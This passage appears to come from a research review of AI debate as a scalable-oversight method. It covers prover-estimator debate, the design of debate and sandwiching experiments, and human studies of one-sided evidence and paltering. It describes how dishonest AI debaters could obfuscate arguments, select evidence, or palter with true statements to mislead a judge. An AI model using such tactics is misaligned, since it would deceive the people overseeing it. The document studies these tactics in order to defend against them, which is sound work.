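Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the opponent's task. They first released the method in 2025. One debater, the prover, makes the argument. The other, the estimator, does not have to find an error and only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
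2. The prover breaks the argument for the answer into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these claims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
4. The prover chooses one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process with that claim until they reach one simple enough for a human judge to check.

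The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The prover first gets a small reward that depends on how closely the estimator's first probability agrees with her answer. She then earns points when his probabilities for the smaller claims do not fit the probability he gave for the larger one, but only if she has correctly said whether he was too high or too low. In the last round, the human judgment replaces his estimates.

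To see why obfuscation stops helping the prover, suppose she presents the false 100-step argument in a single round. The estimator knows that the conclusion is false but not where the error is. He says that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. He therefore gives each step a 99% chance of being true and the conclusion no chance, and these estimates are consistent with each other. The prover must now find a step where his estimate is badly wrong. She doesn't know where the error is either, so she will almost certainly choose a true step, where his estimate is off by one percentage point, and earn almost nothing.

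Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. In both, d is the number of rounds, and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If an honest prover can answer every claim in her argument correctly, and the argument is no more sensitive than ρ allows, her expected score is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does. If the prover is dishonest, some estimator can hold her average score to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin the estimator can shrink by working harder. A prover who wants a high score must therefore answer correctly. The second guarantee holds even when she obfuscates, and the estimator needs only somewhat more computing power than she does.

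The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate. It also establishes only that a suitable estimator exists. The proof uses the correct answers to construct it, so in practice developers would have to train an estimator and hope it comes close to the one in the proof. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so a prover with 100 steps would have to present them a few at a time over several rounds.

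### The price of excluding fragile arguments

The estimator's strategy against the false argument would work just as well against a true one. If all 100 steps are correct, a dishonest estimator can still say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 99% chance of being correct. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, so an honest prover has almost no error to identify in any single step, but together the estimates make a true conclusion look impossible.

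The first guarantee therefore depends on a stability assumption. An argument is ρ-stable if doubting each claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For the 100-step argument, ρ is 100, because a 1% doubt about each step can overturn the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies find a drug effective, in a case where two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to reverse the majority. To deny the claim completely, an estimator would have to give each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is only 4. An honest prover can expose errors that large much more easily.

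An honest prover may lose when the only available argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the method err on the side of rejecting true answers rather than accepting false ones. They write that stability is needed only for usefulness, not for safety. Their judge in effect rejects long, unstable arguments, so a prover who expects this has a reason to look for a more stable one. She needs to find only one, but nobody yet knows how often she could. Mathematical proofs usually fail if one step fails, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check the mathematical parts of an argument, leaving their method for claims that rest on noisy evidence.

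An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three of the six authors found the error and replaced the definition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, explicitly rules out fragile arguments. The opponent can either choose a claim to dispute or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the advocate loses. For example, if an advocate claims that a majority of papers support some conclusion because 50 of 99 do, the opponent can object that a single bad paper could reverse the result.

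If she says that two-thirds of the papers support the claim when no majority does, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong or misdescribed. The opponent can pick one of those papers at random and have at least a 25% chance of finding a false claim, without knowing where the errors are. If the debate goes through three such rounds, his chance of reaching a false claim at the end is at least 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. By comparison, with 99 claims in each round, checking everything would mean examining nearly a million claims.

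This method works for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if debaters can learn about human judgments only by asking for them one at a time. If the sturdiest argument for a claim is a 100-step chain, finding an error would still take on the order of 100 checks. Improving on that would require further assumptions about how human judgments relate to one another.

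### Whether obfuscation is a problem in practice

The theory does not show how often dishonest debaters will find or use obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think AI debaters could learn to use them in training, because human debaters arrived at the tactic without anyone planning it. But the honest debaters in those trials may not have argued as well as they could have. A case built on several independent lines of evidence would have been less fragile.

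Later debate experiments have not settled the matter. Michael and colleagues left it to future studies with harder questions, and debate researchers have since acknowledged that the experiments that followed were too weak to detect the problem. One reason is that many of them used questions where the judge only lacked a document, so a single quotation could often refute a lie and a dishonest debater had little room to build a long chain of steps.

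Other ways of creating an expertise gap have drawbacks too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that hiding information from the judge doesn't weaken her reasoning, so it differs from a gap in which the debaters reason better than she does. Researchers can use a weaker AI model as the judge, but it may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

An experiment can also be too small to detect the effect of obfuscation. If obfuscation lowered judge accuracy from 80% to 75%, an experiment that compared 400 debates with obfuscation and 400 without would miss that difference more often than not. In a more direct test, skilled debaters would write both obfuscated arguments and sound ones of the same length, and researchers would measure how often well-informed opponents could find the errors. No experiment of this kind seems to have appeared by October 2026,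 and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave trials of their own method with language models to future work.

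## How an experiment separates tracking truth from rewarding appearance

An experimenter needs questions with known answers, and cases where the false answer has a good advocate, to tell a judge who follows the truth from one who follows good presentation. True arguments are often well made, so without such cases the two judges will often reach the same verdict. The experimenter also has to rule out other reasons why a judge might be right or wrong. AI researchers have a fairly standard design for this. Most of it appears in the work of Michael and colleagues, whose judges choose between two answers to a question about a science fiction story they have not read. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses similar questions, with language models as advocates and both people and models as judges.

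### The parts of the design

Both teams take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. To get questions with a clear correct answer and a tempting wrong one, Michael and colleagues keep only those that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that every reader with unlimited time got right. They pair the correct answer with the wrong one that readers most often called the best distractor.

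Besides withholding the story, the experiment has to hide other clues to the answer from the judge. Dishonest debaters often take longer to write, so the judge sees neither debater's statement until both have submitted theirs. Nobody judges two questions about the same story, because the first debate would give away part of the plot. These precautions seem to have worked, since judges began 91% of debates by giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

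Random assignment of sides matters because judges could be right simply by following the better debater if that debater always argued for the truth. Some answers are also easier to defend than others, regardless of who defends them. Khan and colleagues therefore have each model argue both sides when they compare two models, and they run every consultancy twice, once for each answer.

A judge who answers correctly after a debate might have been able to guess the answer without it. To check this, researchers give some judges only the question and the two answers, and use their accuracy as a baseline. This baseline can be higher than chance. People in Khan and colleagues' experiment scored 60% this way, so judges who see a debate have to score above 60% to show that it helped. With an AI judge, a high baseline can also reveal that the story the questions are about was in the model's training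 data.

The ceiling is the accuracy of a judge who can read the source. A researcher who doesn't measure it might blame deception for errors that come from ambiguous questions or a faulty answer key. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters how defensible each official answer was, and estimated from the replies that a fully informed judge would score about 92.5%. A judge who scores 84% is then 8.5 points below the ceiling, though 16 points below a perfect score.

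Khan and colleagues combine the floor and ceiling in a measure called performance gap recovered:

(accuracy with the format − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor is 60%, the ceiling 90% and accuracy after a debate 81%, debate has closed 70% of the gap.

Debates have two speakers, so judges might do better in them just because they read more. Khan and colleagues limit every transcript to 900 words over three rounds, with 150 words a round for each debater or 300 for a consultant. Length limits also stop advocates from winning by writing more. When the team asked models for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, the AI judge tended to prefer the longer ones. Models follow such requests only roughly, so the team asked for 100 words and rejected arguments outside a range of 70 to 150. Even with equal limits, judges may read different amounts if they can decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues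 let them do so, and consultancies with human advocates lasted four rounds on average, against 2.7 for debates.

Judges may also favour whichever answer comes first. Khan and colleagues show each debate to their AI judges twice, the second time with the order reversed. A judge who always picked the first answer would be right once and wrong once, scoring 50%. If the true answer usually came first, the same judge would score well. Michael and colleagues instead have both debaters write their opening statements at the same time, so neither can frame the question first and the dishonest debater cannot build a story around the honest one's argument.

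### Sandwiching

In these story experiments, the judge lacks only a document. Researchers can also test judges who lack knowledge or skill, using a design called sandwiching. Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned it into an experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts check the results only once the non-experts think they have succeeded.

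Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice, an example they take from Cotra. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any one doctor, along with much that is outdated or wrong. People without medical training have to find a way to get only sound advice from it and decide for themselves when their method works. Doctors then judge whether they were right. If the doctors had helped earlier, a good result might show only that doctors can supervise the model. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the design to people who describe the software they want and have a model write it. It measures success by how close non-expert supervision comes to expert supervision.

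Bowman and colleagues tested a simpler version, with an answer key in place of the experts. Five people answered difficult exam questions, and another five answered questions about stories they had only five minutes to read, first with a chat assistant's help and then without it. In each group, one person working without the assistant scored far above the average of the other four, with 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. The researchers excluded both from the results because the design requires participants who know less than the model. They acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, so participants did not have to judge on their own whether their methods were reliable.

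The remaining participants scored higher with the assistant than they did unaided, and higher than the model did alone. *Confirmation bias*, which reanalyses the data, suggests that some of this gain on the exam questions may come from participants simply answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. Participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right.

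Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. She will score 55%. A model gets 60% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she answers the questions she knows and copies the model on the rest, she will score 76%. She beats the model by 16 points without detecting any of its errors on the questions she couldn't answer herself. A researcher could see this by scoring those questions separately, because on them she is right exactly as often as the model.

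### Why average accuracy can mislead

A judge's average also doesn't always show which kind of advocate she believes. The table shows how four invented judges would do over many consultancies. The deception rate is the share of dishonest advocates who get the judge to pick the false answer.

| Judge | Right when the advocate is honest | Deception rate | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every advocate | 100% | 100% | 50% |
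| Believes no advocate | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has some skill | 88% | 40% | 74% |

Average accuracy alone does not distinguish the credulous judge from the one who rejects everything. The skilled judge resembles the judges who questioned human consultants in the study by Michael and colleagues, and even she accepts two lies in five. In a debate, one side always argues for the false answer, so the share of cases that side wins is the judge's error rate.

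Average accuracy also depends on how often advocates tell the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical procedure, OpenTrust, in which a model chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, the model tested chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge using OpenTrust would therefore be more than 90% accurate without supervising the model at all, but she would also believe every wrong answer it argued for, a deception rate of 100%.

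### Scoring the judge's confidence

A verdict does not show how sure the judge was. Michael and colleagues ask judges for a probability and score them by

log2(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times she chose to continue for another round. The best possible score is zero. A judge who continues three times and puts 90% on the correct answer scores −0.15 for her probability and −0.15 for the extra rounds, or −0.30 in all. If she puts only 10% on the correct answer, she scores −3.47. Saying 50% at the start and stopping there scores −1.

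Michael and colleagues prove that judges always get their best expected score under this rule by reporting what they really believe. Statisticians call such a rule a strictly proper scoring rule. A judge who is 70% sure and reports 70% can expect −0.88 before the deduction for rounds. If she reports 95% instead, her expected score falls to −1.35, because she would lose many more points in the 30% of cases where she is wrong.

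The penalty for each round keeps judges from continuing until the debaters have quoted the whole story, which would close the expertise gap. The researchers estimate that a judge who is 90% sure should still continue for another round if it would raise her confidence by two percentage points. Debaters face no penalty, because it would give a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly, perhaps by arguing badly.

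Judges can be right most of the time and still score poorly. Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24, lower than if they had answered 50% at the start. If they had stated 74% confidence in their answer every time, they would have averaged −0.83 before any deduction for extra rounds. Those rounds explain only about 0.2 points of the shortfall, and the rest comes from how poorly their confidence matched their accuracy.

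Expected calibration error measures this mismatch. The researcher sorts judgments into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of judgments. Suppose a judge makes 40 judgments at 95% confidence and gets 32 right, then makes 60 at 65% and gets 39 right. The gap is 15 points in the first bin and zero in the second, so her calibration error is 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 0, or 6 points. Bowman and colleagues describe a version that averages across bins without weighting, which would give 7.5 points here, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

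A low calibration error does not make a judge useful. One who always says 50% and is right half the time has no calibration error. In small samples, luck alone can also make a well-calibrated judge look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated judge makes ten judgments at 80% confidence, her accuracy will differ from 80% by about ten points on average. Michael and colleagues had between 76 and 154 final judgments in each setting, spread over several bins, so small differences in calibration error between settings mean little.

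### Scoring the advocates

An experimenter can also measure how persuasive each advocate is. Khan and colleagues use Elo ratings, which were designed for ranking chess players. If two debaters have ratings E1 and E2, the judge should side with the first in this share of their debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((E2 − E1)/400))

A debater is expected to win 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, 64% with a lead of 100 points and 76% with a lead of 200. The ratings are calculated from the judge's verdicts alone, so they measure persuasiveness regardless of which answer is true. They also depend on the judge, and Khan and colleagues got different ratings for the same debaters from different AI judges.

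To measure whether a debater's persuasiveness favors the truth, the researchers give each debater one rating for arguing the true side and another for arguing the false side. Suppose a model is rated 150 on the true side and 50 on the false side. If it debates a copy of itself, the true side should win 64% of the time. If training raises those ratings to 350 and 150, the true side should win 76% of the time. If training instead raises both to 250, the true side should win only half the time, even though the model has become more persuasive on both sides. A single overall rating would be the same after either kind of training.

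Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare what an advocate would earn by telling the truth and by lying. Their agent score difference is

log(p_true) − log(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an advocate has argued for it, and p_false is the probability she assigns to the false answer after an advocate has argued for it. These come from separate sessions, so they need not add up to one.

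In the lighthouse case, a judge might put 80% on the empty oil can after hearing an advocate for it, and 60% on murder after hearing an advocate for murder. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is 0.29. She would pick the false answer in the second session, but the honest advocate would still score higher, so training on her ratings would slightly favour honesty. If she believed every advocate completely, the difference would be zero and training would favour neither honesty nor lying. A negative difference would mean that training favours lying.

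When two copies of a model debate and write at the same time, the judge sees the same transcript whichever copy has the true side. The two probabilities therefore add up to one, so the measure only reflects how strongly the judge believes the truth. It is more useful for comparing debate with single-advocate formats. Because the logarithm of zero is infinite, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use a measure based on squared errors in their experiments.

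### How many judgments are enough

Suppose judges are really right 74% of the time in consultancies and 84% of the time in debates. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect the difference, by the usual standard that luck alone would produce so large a difference less than 5% of the time. For 80% power, the number of judgments needed in each format is roughly

7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

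where p1 and p2 are the two accuracies. That comes to about 256. To detect a rise from 74% to 79%, an experiment would need about 1,125 judgments per format.

Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 74% of 96 consultancies and 84% of 154 debates, all with human advocates. An experiment of that size would detect a true difference of ten points slightly less than half the time. Their result just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04) and remained significant after they allowed for differences between judges (p = 0.049). But when power is this low, experiments that reach significance tend to be those where chance has enlarged the difference, so the true gap may well be smaller than ten points.

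The formula also assumes that judgments are independent, but judgments of the same question tend to be right or wrong together because some questions are harder than others. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgments in their final test, but on only 47 questions, which is weaker evidence of how judges would handle new questions than 953 judgments on 953 questions would be. The number of participants also matters. *Confirmation bias* reports that, with 192 participants, its first study had an 85% chance of detecting a small effect in its main test.

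### What a null result can mean

If an experiment finds that judges do no better with debate than with consultancy, debate may simply not help. There are other possible explanations, and each calls for a different check:

- The liars may have been weak. An opponent adds little when the judge would have seen through the lie anyway. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4 as a consultant, judges were right more often when it argued for the false answer (87%) than for the true one (74%). A low deception rate in consultancy is a warning sign. Weak liars can also make debate look safer than it is, because nobody has tried the tactics that might defeat it.
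- The truth-tellers may have been weak. An honest debater can lose by overlooking a decisive quotation, and Michael and colleagues found missed evidence of this kind in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong. Someone who knows the source has to read the lost debates to find out.
- There may have been too few cases. With 100 judgments per format and accuracy around 80%, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points either way. Finding no difference would then be compatible with a benefit of ten points.
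- The judges may already have known the answers. If they score 85% alone and the ceiling is 90%, no format can add more than five points.

### Assigned and chosen sides

Randomly assigning answers to advocates gives an experiment as many false cases as true ones. If advocates chose their own answers and were right 90% of the time, 1,000 sessions would include only 100 false cases. But judges may treat an advocate who lies half the time differently from an AI system that is usually right.

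The skilled judge believes 88% of honest advocates and 40% of dishonest ones. When half the advocates are honest, her accuracy is 74%, well above the 50% she would get by believing everyone. If 90% were honest and she judged the same way, her accuracy would be about 85%, below the 90% she would get by believing everyone. But she probably would not judge the same way, because she might stop looking for errors if she knew the advocate was usually right. An experiment with assigned sides cannot measure that change, so *Confirmation bias* tells its participants that the model is correct most of the time but not always.

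Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, test both arrangements. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would choose and an opponent defends the other. The researchers look separately at cases where the model chose the wrong answer, to see whether the judge accepts its mistakes. In open consultancy, their AI judges found the consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. A harder test would also train the consultant to convince the judge. *Confirmation bias* credits this test to Roger, who introduced open consultancy, and acknowledges that neither it nor Kenton and colleagues trained the consultant this way.

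When a model chooses which side to argue, the results depend on how honest and accurate current models are. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to open consultancy because a future model might choose differently.

Assigning sides also makes consultancy easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues concede that their consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Debate might do better only because the judge always hears an argument for the correct answer, even if the debaters' rebuttals don't help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes this qualification when it summarises the evidence for debate. A stricter comparison, sometimes called double consultancy, gives the judge a separate argument for each answer with no rebuttals. If debate still does better, the rebuttals are the more likely reason.

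A model told to defend a falsehood may also do it badly. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that all such experiments assume models can imitate dishonest behaviour reasonably well when asked.

### AI models as judges

AI judges are cheap and don't get tired. Kenton and colleagues used them throughout, which let them cover nine tasks with about 5 million model calls, a scale that would be impractical with human judges. Researchers can also give the same transcript to weaker and stronger models to see how the judge's ability affects the verdict.

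An AI judge may have seen the source text in training. QuALITY's science fiction stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 was probably trained on them. They used only human judges, but warn that an AI judge might rely on memory instead of the debate. Kenton and colleagues note that developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, so judging a debate may be unfamiliar to them, and a poor result could reflect the judge's inexperience more than any fault in debate.

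AI judges also make mistakes that people make less often or not at all. Khan and colleagues found that their AI judges sometimes accepted quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions to trust only verified ones. Weaker models were especially sensitive to the order of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict because the answers had been swapped, with more than 98% confidence both times. Running the test again with the order swapped corrects the average accuracy for this effect but does not make either verdict more trustworthy.

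When Khan and colleagues gave people and GPT-4-Turbo the same transcripts, the model was overconfident, while the people judging debates were underconfident. A developer might accept only verdicts above 75% confidence and send the rest for review. If the developer had tested that threshold only on people, the threshold would let through more errors than expected once an AI model replaced them.

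## Experiments from psychology, economics and law on one-sided evidence

In theory, an advocate who presents only the true evidence that helps their side can badly mislead a trusting judge but gains much less against a sceptical one. Psychologists and economists have tried to find out whether ordinary people are more like the trusting judge or the sceptical one. In the clearest tests, the experimenter gives people selected evidence, tells them it is selected, and checks whether they allow for what was left out.

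### One side of a lawsuit

*On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) used short legal cases adapted from real ones. In one, David Thornton, a union official, visits a drugstore to talk to its staff. The manager tells him to see them in a back room during their breaks. The union contract allows the store to require this, but it has never done so before. Thornton says he would rather be arrested, and the manager has the police handcuff him for trespassing. Thornton is not convicted, and he sues for false arrest. He argues that the store had let him talk to staff on the shop floor for three years and had him arrested only to intimidate him. The store argues that the contract entitled it to make the demand, regardless of what it had allowed before.

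In the first experiment, 137 students at San Jose State University worked through six cases. Some served as jurors, who read a neutral summary and both sides' arguments and then voted. The others read the summary, either alone or with one side's arguments, and estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. Their instructions said repeatedly that the jurors had read more than they had. Neither side's arguments added any facts to the summary, so a student who had read only Thornton's arguments could have guessed most of the store's.

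In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver speeches of about four minutes for each side in two of the cases. The jurors in both experiments also estimated how the other jurors had voted. The table gives the average estimates.

| Arguments the student had | Estimated votes for plaintiff, written cases | Estimated votes for plaintiff, filmed speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's only | 12.3 | 12.6 |
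| Both sides' | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Defendant's only | 9.5 | 7.7 |

Students who heard one side leaned towards it in both experiments, but the size of the effect is uncertain. For the two cases used in both, the gap between students who heard only the plaintiff and those who heard only the defendant was about 3.6 votes when the cases were presented in writing and 4.9 when they were presented on film. When students at Stanford read the same two cases, the gap was 7.1.

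Brenner and colleagues also asked each student for a range that they were 90% sure contained the right number. Students who had read one side gave slightly narrower ranges than the jurors (10.4 votes against 11.1), although they had more to be unsure about and should have given wider ones. Brenner and colleagues attribute this to one side's case being consistent, while two opposing cases conflict and leave a reader less sure. Yet when the researchers asked the Stanford students, 60% said that seeing both sides would make them more confident.

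The evidence that one-sided reading made the estimates less accurate is weaker. Students who read only the plaintiff's arguments missed the jurors' actual vote by an average of 22 percentage points, compared with 18 for the jurors. But students who read only the defendant's arguments were as accurate as the jurors. The jurors overestimated the plaintiff's support by nine points, an error that the students who read only the defendant's side happened not to make.

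One-sided arguments had the most influence when the jurors split almost evenly and when both sides' arguments were strong, and little influence when nearly all the jurors agreed. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if this one holds, an advocate has the most to gain from selecting evidence when the question is close.

The students were predicting an opinion, so these cases have no ground truth. The experiments show that people make too little allowance for arguments they haven't heard. This makes people easier to persuade of something false, but the experiments don't show that happening. Brenner and colleagues also wrote all the arguments in advance, so nobody had to look for evidence, and the experiments can't show whether two opposed parties would uncover more than one neutral investigator.

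### Numbers that a computer leaves out

The students took part for course credit, and they might have thought harder about the missing side if they had been paid for accuracy. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants for accuracy. He also replaced legal argument with arithmetic, so that he could calculate exactly what a careful participant should conclude.

In Enke's experiment at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed some of the other five. If the participant had guessed high, it showed every remaining number above 100, and if there were fewer than three, it added lower ones to make three. If the participant had guessed low, it did the reverse. Enke compares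 this to news sources that report what fits their audience's views. He explained the rule to all participants, who had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

In one round, the first number was 150 and the computer then showed 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, and the possible numbers below 100 average 70. The best estimate was therefore

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

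which happened to be exactly right. The four visible numbers alone average 130. A control group of 38 people saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each missing one, so they had the same information without having to infer anything. Their average estimate was 109.8, while the 74 people in the main group averaged 119.4.

Participants had a financial incentive to be accurate. An estimate that the computer picked for payment earned €18 minus 0.2 times the square of the error, or nothing if the error was larger than about 9.5. An answer of 130 in this round would have earned nothing. Over all eight rounds, the main group's estimates were worth €6.33 on average and the control group's €10.32.

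Enke measures neglect of the missing numbers with a score, χ:

estimate = correct estimate + χ × (average of visible numbers − correct estimate)

A participant who fully allows for the missing numbers scores 0, and one who ignores them scores 1. The main group averaged 0.49 after Enke capped extreme values.

Enke's data suggest that this average reflects a mixture of people, rather than everyone making about half the necessary correction. Only 53% of participants followed a recognisable rule, even though three matching answers out of eight were enough to count. Of those, 87% corrected either exactly or not at all. The other 47% answered erratically, though they too leaned towards ignoring what they couldn't see.

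In the earlier example of a judge weighing ten findings, a similar mixture of half trusting and half sceptical judges would have an overall accuracy of about 70% against a lone advocate with no limit, compared with 90% if an opponent could speak too.

### Why people ignore what they cannot see

Participants may have found the correction too difficult, or they may never have thought about the missing numbers. Enke's evidence mostly supports the second explanation. He asked participants to suppose that ten draws were all above 100, or all below, and to estimate their average. Almost 80% got it right, so most could do the necessary calculation.

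He then ran a version in which the computer chose at random which numbers to hide. Participants no longer had to correct for selection and only had to count each missing number as 100, the average of all possible draws. They still ignored the missing numbers about as much as before, which suggests that many people average the numbers they see, whether or not someone selected them.

Harder arithmetic made neglect worse, even when the missing numbers were just as easy to infer. In one comparison, every missing number was 70. Some participants saw numbers such as 130, 130, 130 and 130, while others saw numbers such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. The second group's neglect scores were about 0.2 to 0.3 higher, although they spent longer on the task. Enke thinks the arithmetic distracted them from what was missing. An advocate might get a similar effect by giving the judge many accurate but complicated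 figures.

When Enke added an on-screen reminder to pay attention to the numbers participants could not see, the average neglect score fell from 0.5 to 0.3 and the median from 0.5 to 0.1. Brenner and colleagues had found something similar with 149 Stanford students. Before estimating the vote, half of them said whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. That question cut the gap between the two groups of readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker, so their mistake seems to have been failing to think about the other side rather than having a low opinion of it.

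Some participants in the Bonn experiment first completed six practice rounds with feedback on the true average and what their estimate would have earned, but they then neglected the missing numbers as much as participants without the practice. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could see that others had reached different estimates from the same evidence, but few changed their own.

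The reminders may have worked so well because the missing information was easy to infer. Enke's participants knew how many numbers were missing and what they were likely to be, and Brenner's students could reconstruct the other side's arguments from the summary. The judge in the lighthouse case had no such clues. Enke expects correcting for selection to be much harder outside the laboratory.

### Whether people treat silence as bad news

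Enke's computer had nothing to gain from what participants concluded, and people may be warier of a source that does. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested such a source in a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Unravelling requires receivers to assume the worst about a silent sender.

Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders stayed silent. Their choices were consistent with their stated beliefs, so the error seems to come from their beliefs about silent senders rather than from careless choices.

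The earlier example of furnaces scored from 1 to 5 shows how this stops unravelling. Suppose buyers are somewhat suspicious of silence and treat a furnace whose score isn't shown as a 2.5. Salesmen with a 3 or better will show their scores, but those with a 1 or 2 do better by staying quiet. The furnaces with hidden scores then average 1.5, so buyers overestimate them by a full point. Salesmen who correctly predict how buyers will react have no reason to change what they do, so the error can last until buyers learn from it.

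Jin and colleagues say their conclusion about receivers applies only to play without repeated feedback. This seems to conflict with Enke's finding that participants did not improve after practice. The results may differ because players in a disclosure game have only one lesson to learn, that silence usually means bad news, while Enke's participants learned from feedback how far off they were but not why. Many non-expert judges get little feedback of either kind. For example, a patient who chooses a treatment after reading a one-sided article may never find out how the alternative would have worked.

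People also overlook how their evidence was selected when nobody is trying to persuade them. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, had participants in an investment game learn from the outcomes of other people's investments, and found strong evidence of this selection neglect. The bias was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, perhaps because good investors avoid the worst projects, so the outcomes others can observe are better than those of projects in general. The bias was smaller when different people's information was more closely correlated.

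Together with Enke's results, this suggests that an advocate can exploit selection neglect that many people already show. They draw conclusions from whatever evidence they happen to see, so the advocate only has to choose which evidence to show them.

### Misleading with true statements

An advocate usually does more than keep quiet about unfavourable facts. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) studied paltering, which is using true statements to create a false impression. They distinguish it from lying by omission, which is leaving out relevant information, and lying by commission, which is saying something false. A seller whose car has a faulty transmission could lie by omission by not mentioning it, lie by commission by claiming that it works well, or palter by saying something true about the car that leads the buyer to think the transmission is sound.

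In one of the paper's examples, a recruiter has found only one suitable candidate for a job and wants to offer her modest terms. He tells her that more than 100 people applied and that he interviewed the ten with the strongest credentials. Both statements are true, but they suggest that he could easily hire someone else. In the lighthouse case, the advocate did the same to the judge by quoting Maren's remark to the baker.

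Rogers and colleagues ran two pilot studies and six experiments, mostly about negotiation. Time magazine reports that they had more than 1,750 participants in total, and that over half of the business executives in one study admitted to paltering. Negotiators who paltered were likely to get better terms than those who told the truth, and did about as well as those who lied outright. They were also more likely to end up with no deal. Many preferred paltering to lying because it was easier to justify, since everything they had said was true. But the people they misled judged it almost as harshly as an outright lie.

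These experiments suggest that banning false statements removes only part of an advocate's power to deceive. An honest person may also be more willing to mislead a judge with true statements than with false ones. But the researchers measured bargaining outcomes and moral judgments, not how often a judge picked the correct answer. A negotiator who loses a little money because of a misleading but true statement may not have come to believe a false answer to a factual question.

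There is also reason for caution about the data, because Francesca Gino, a co-author, was at the centre of a Harvard investigation into other research. According to Many Co-Authors, a project by six researchers who had published with her, the university placed her on leave in 2023 and requested the retraction of four other articles over concerns about data tampering. Gino denied wrongdoing and sued Harvard. Many Co-Authors is documenting where the data in her other joint papers came from, and its *Living #49* covers the paltering paper. Inclusion in the project is not evidence of a problem with a paper, but these findings would be more secure if researchers unconnected to the paper replicated them.

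Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, argue that paltering works by violating the norms of communication. Listeners normally expect a speaker to tell them what is relevant, so they draw conclusions from the speaker's choice to mention something. A label saying that a brand of salt is gluten-free is true but may suggest that other brands are not. As the title indicates, people who mean to educate can mislead in this way by accident. If Powell and colleagues are right, a trusting judge is relying on a habit that serves her well in ordinary conversation, where most speakers are trying to be helpful.

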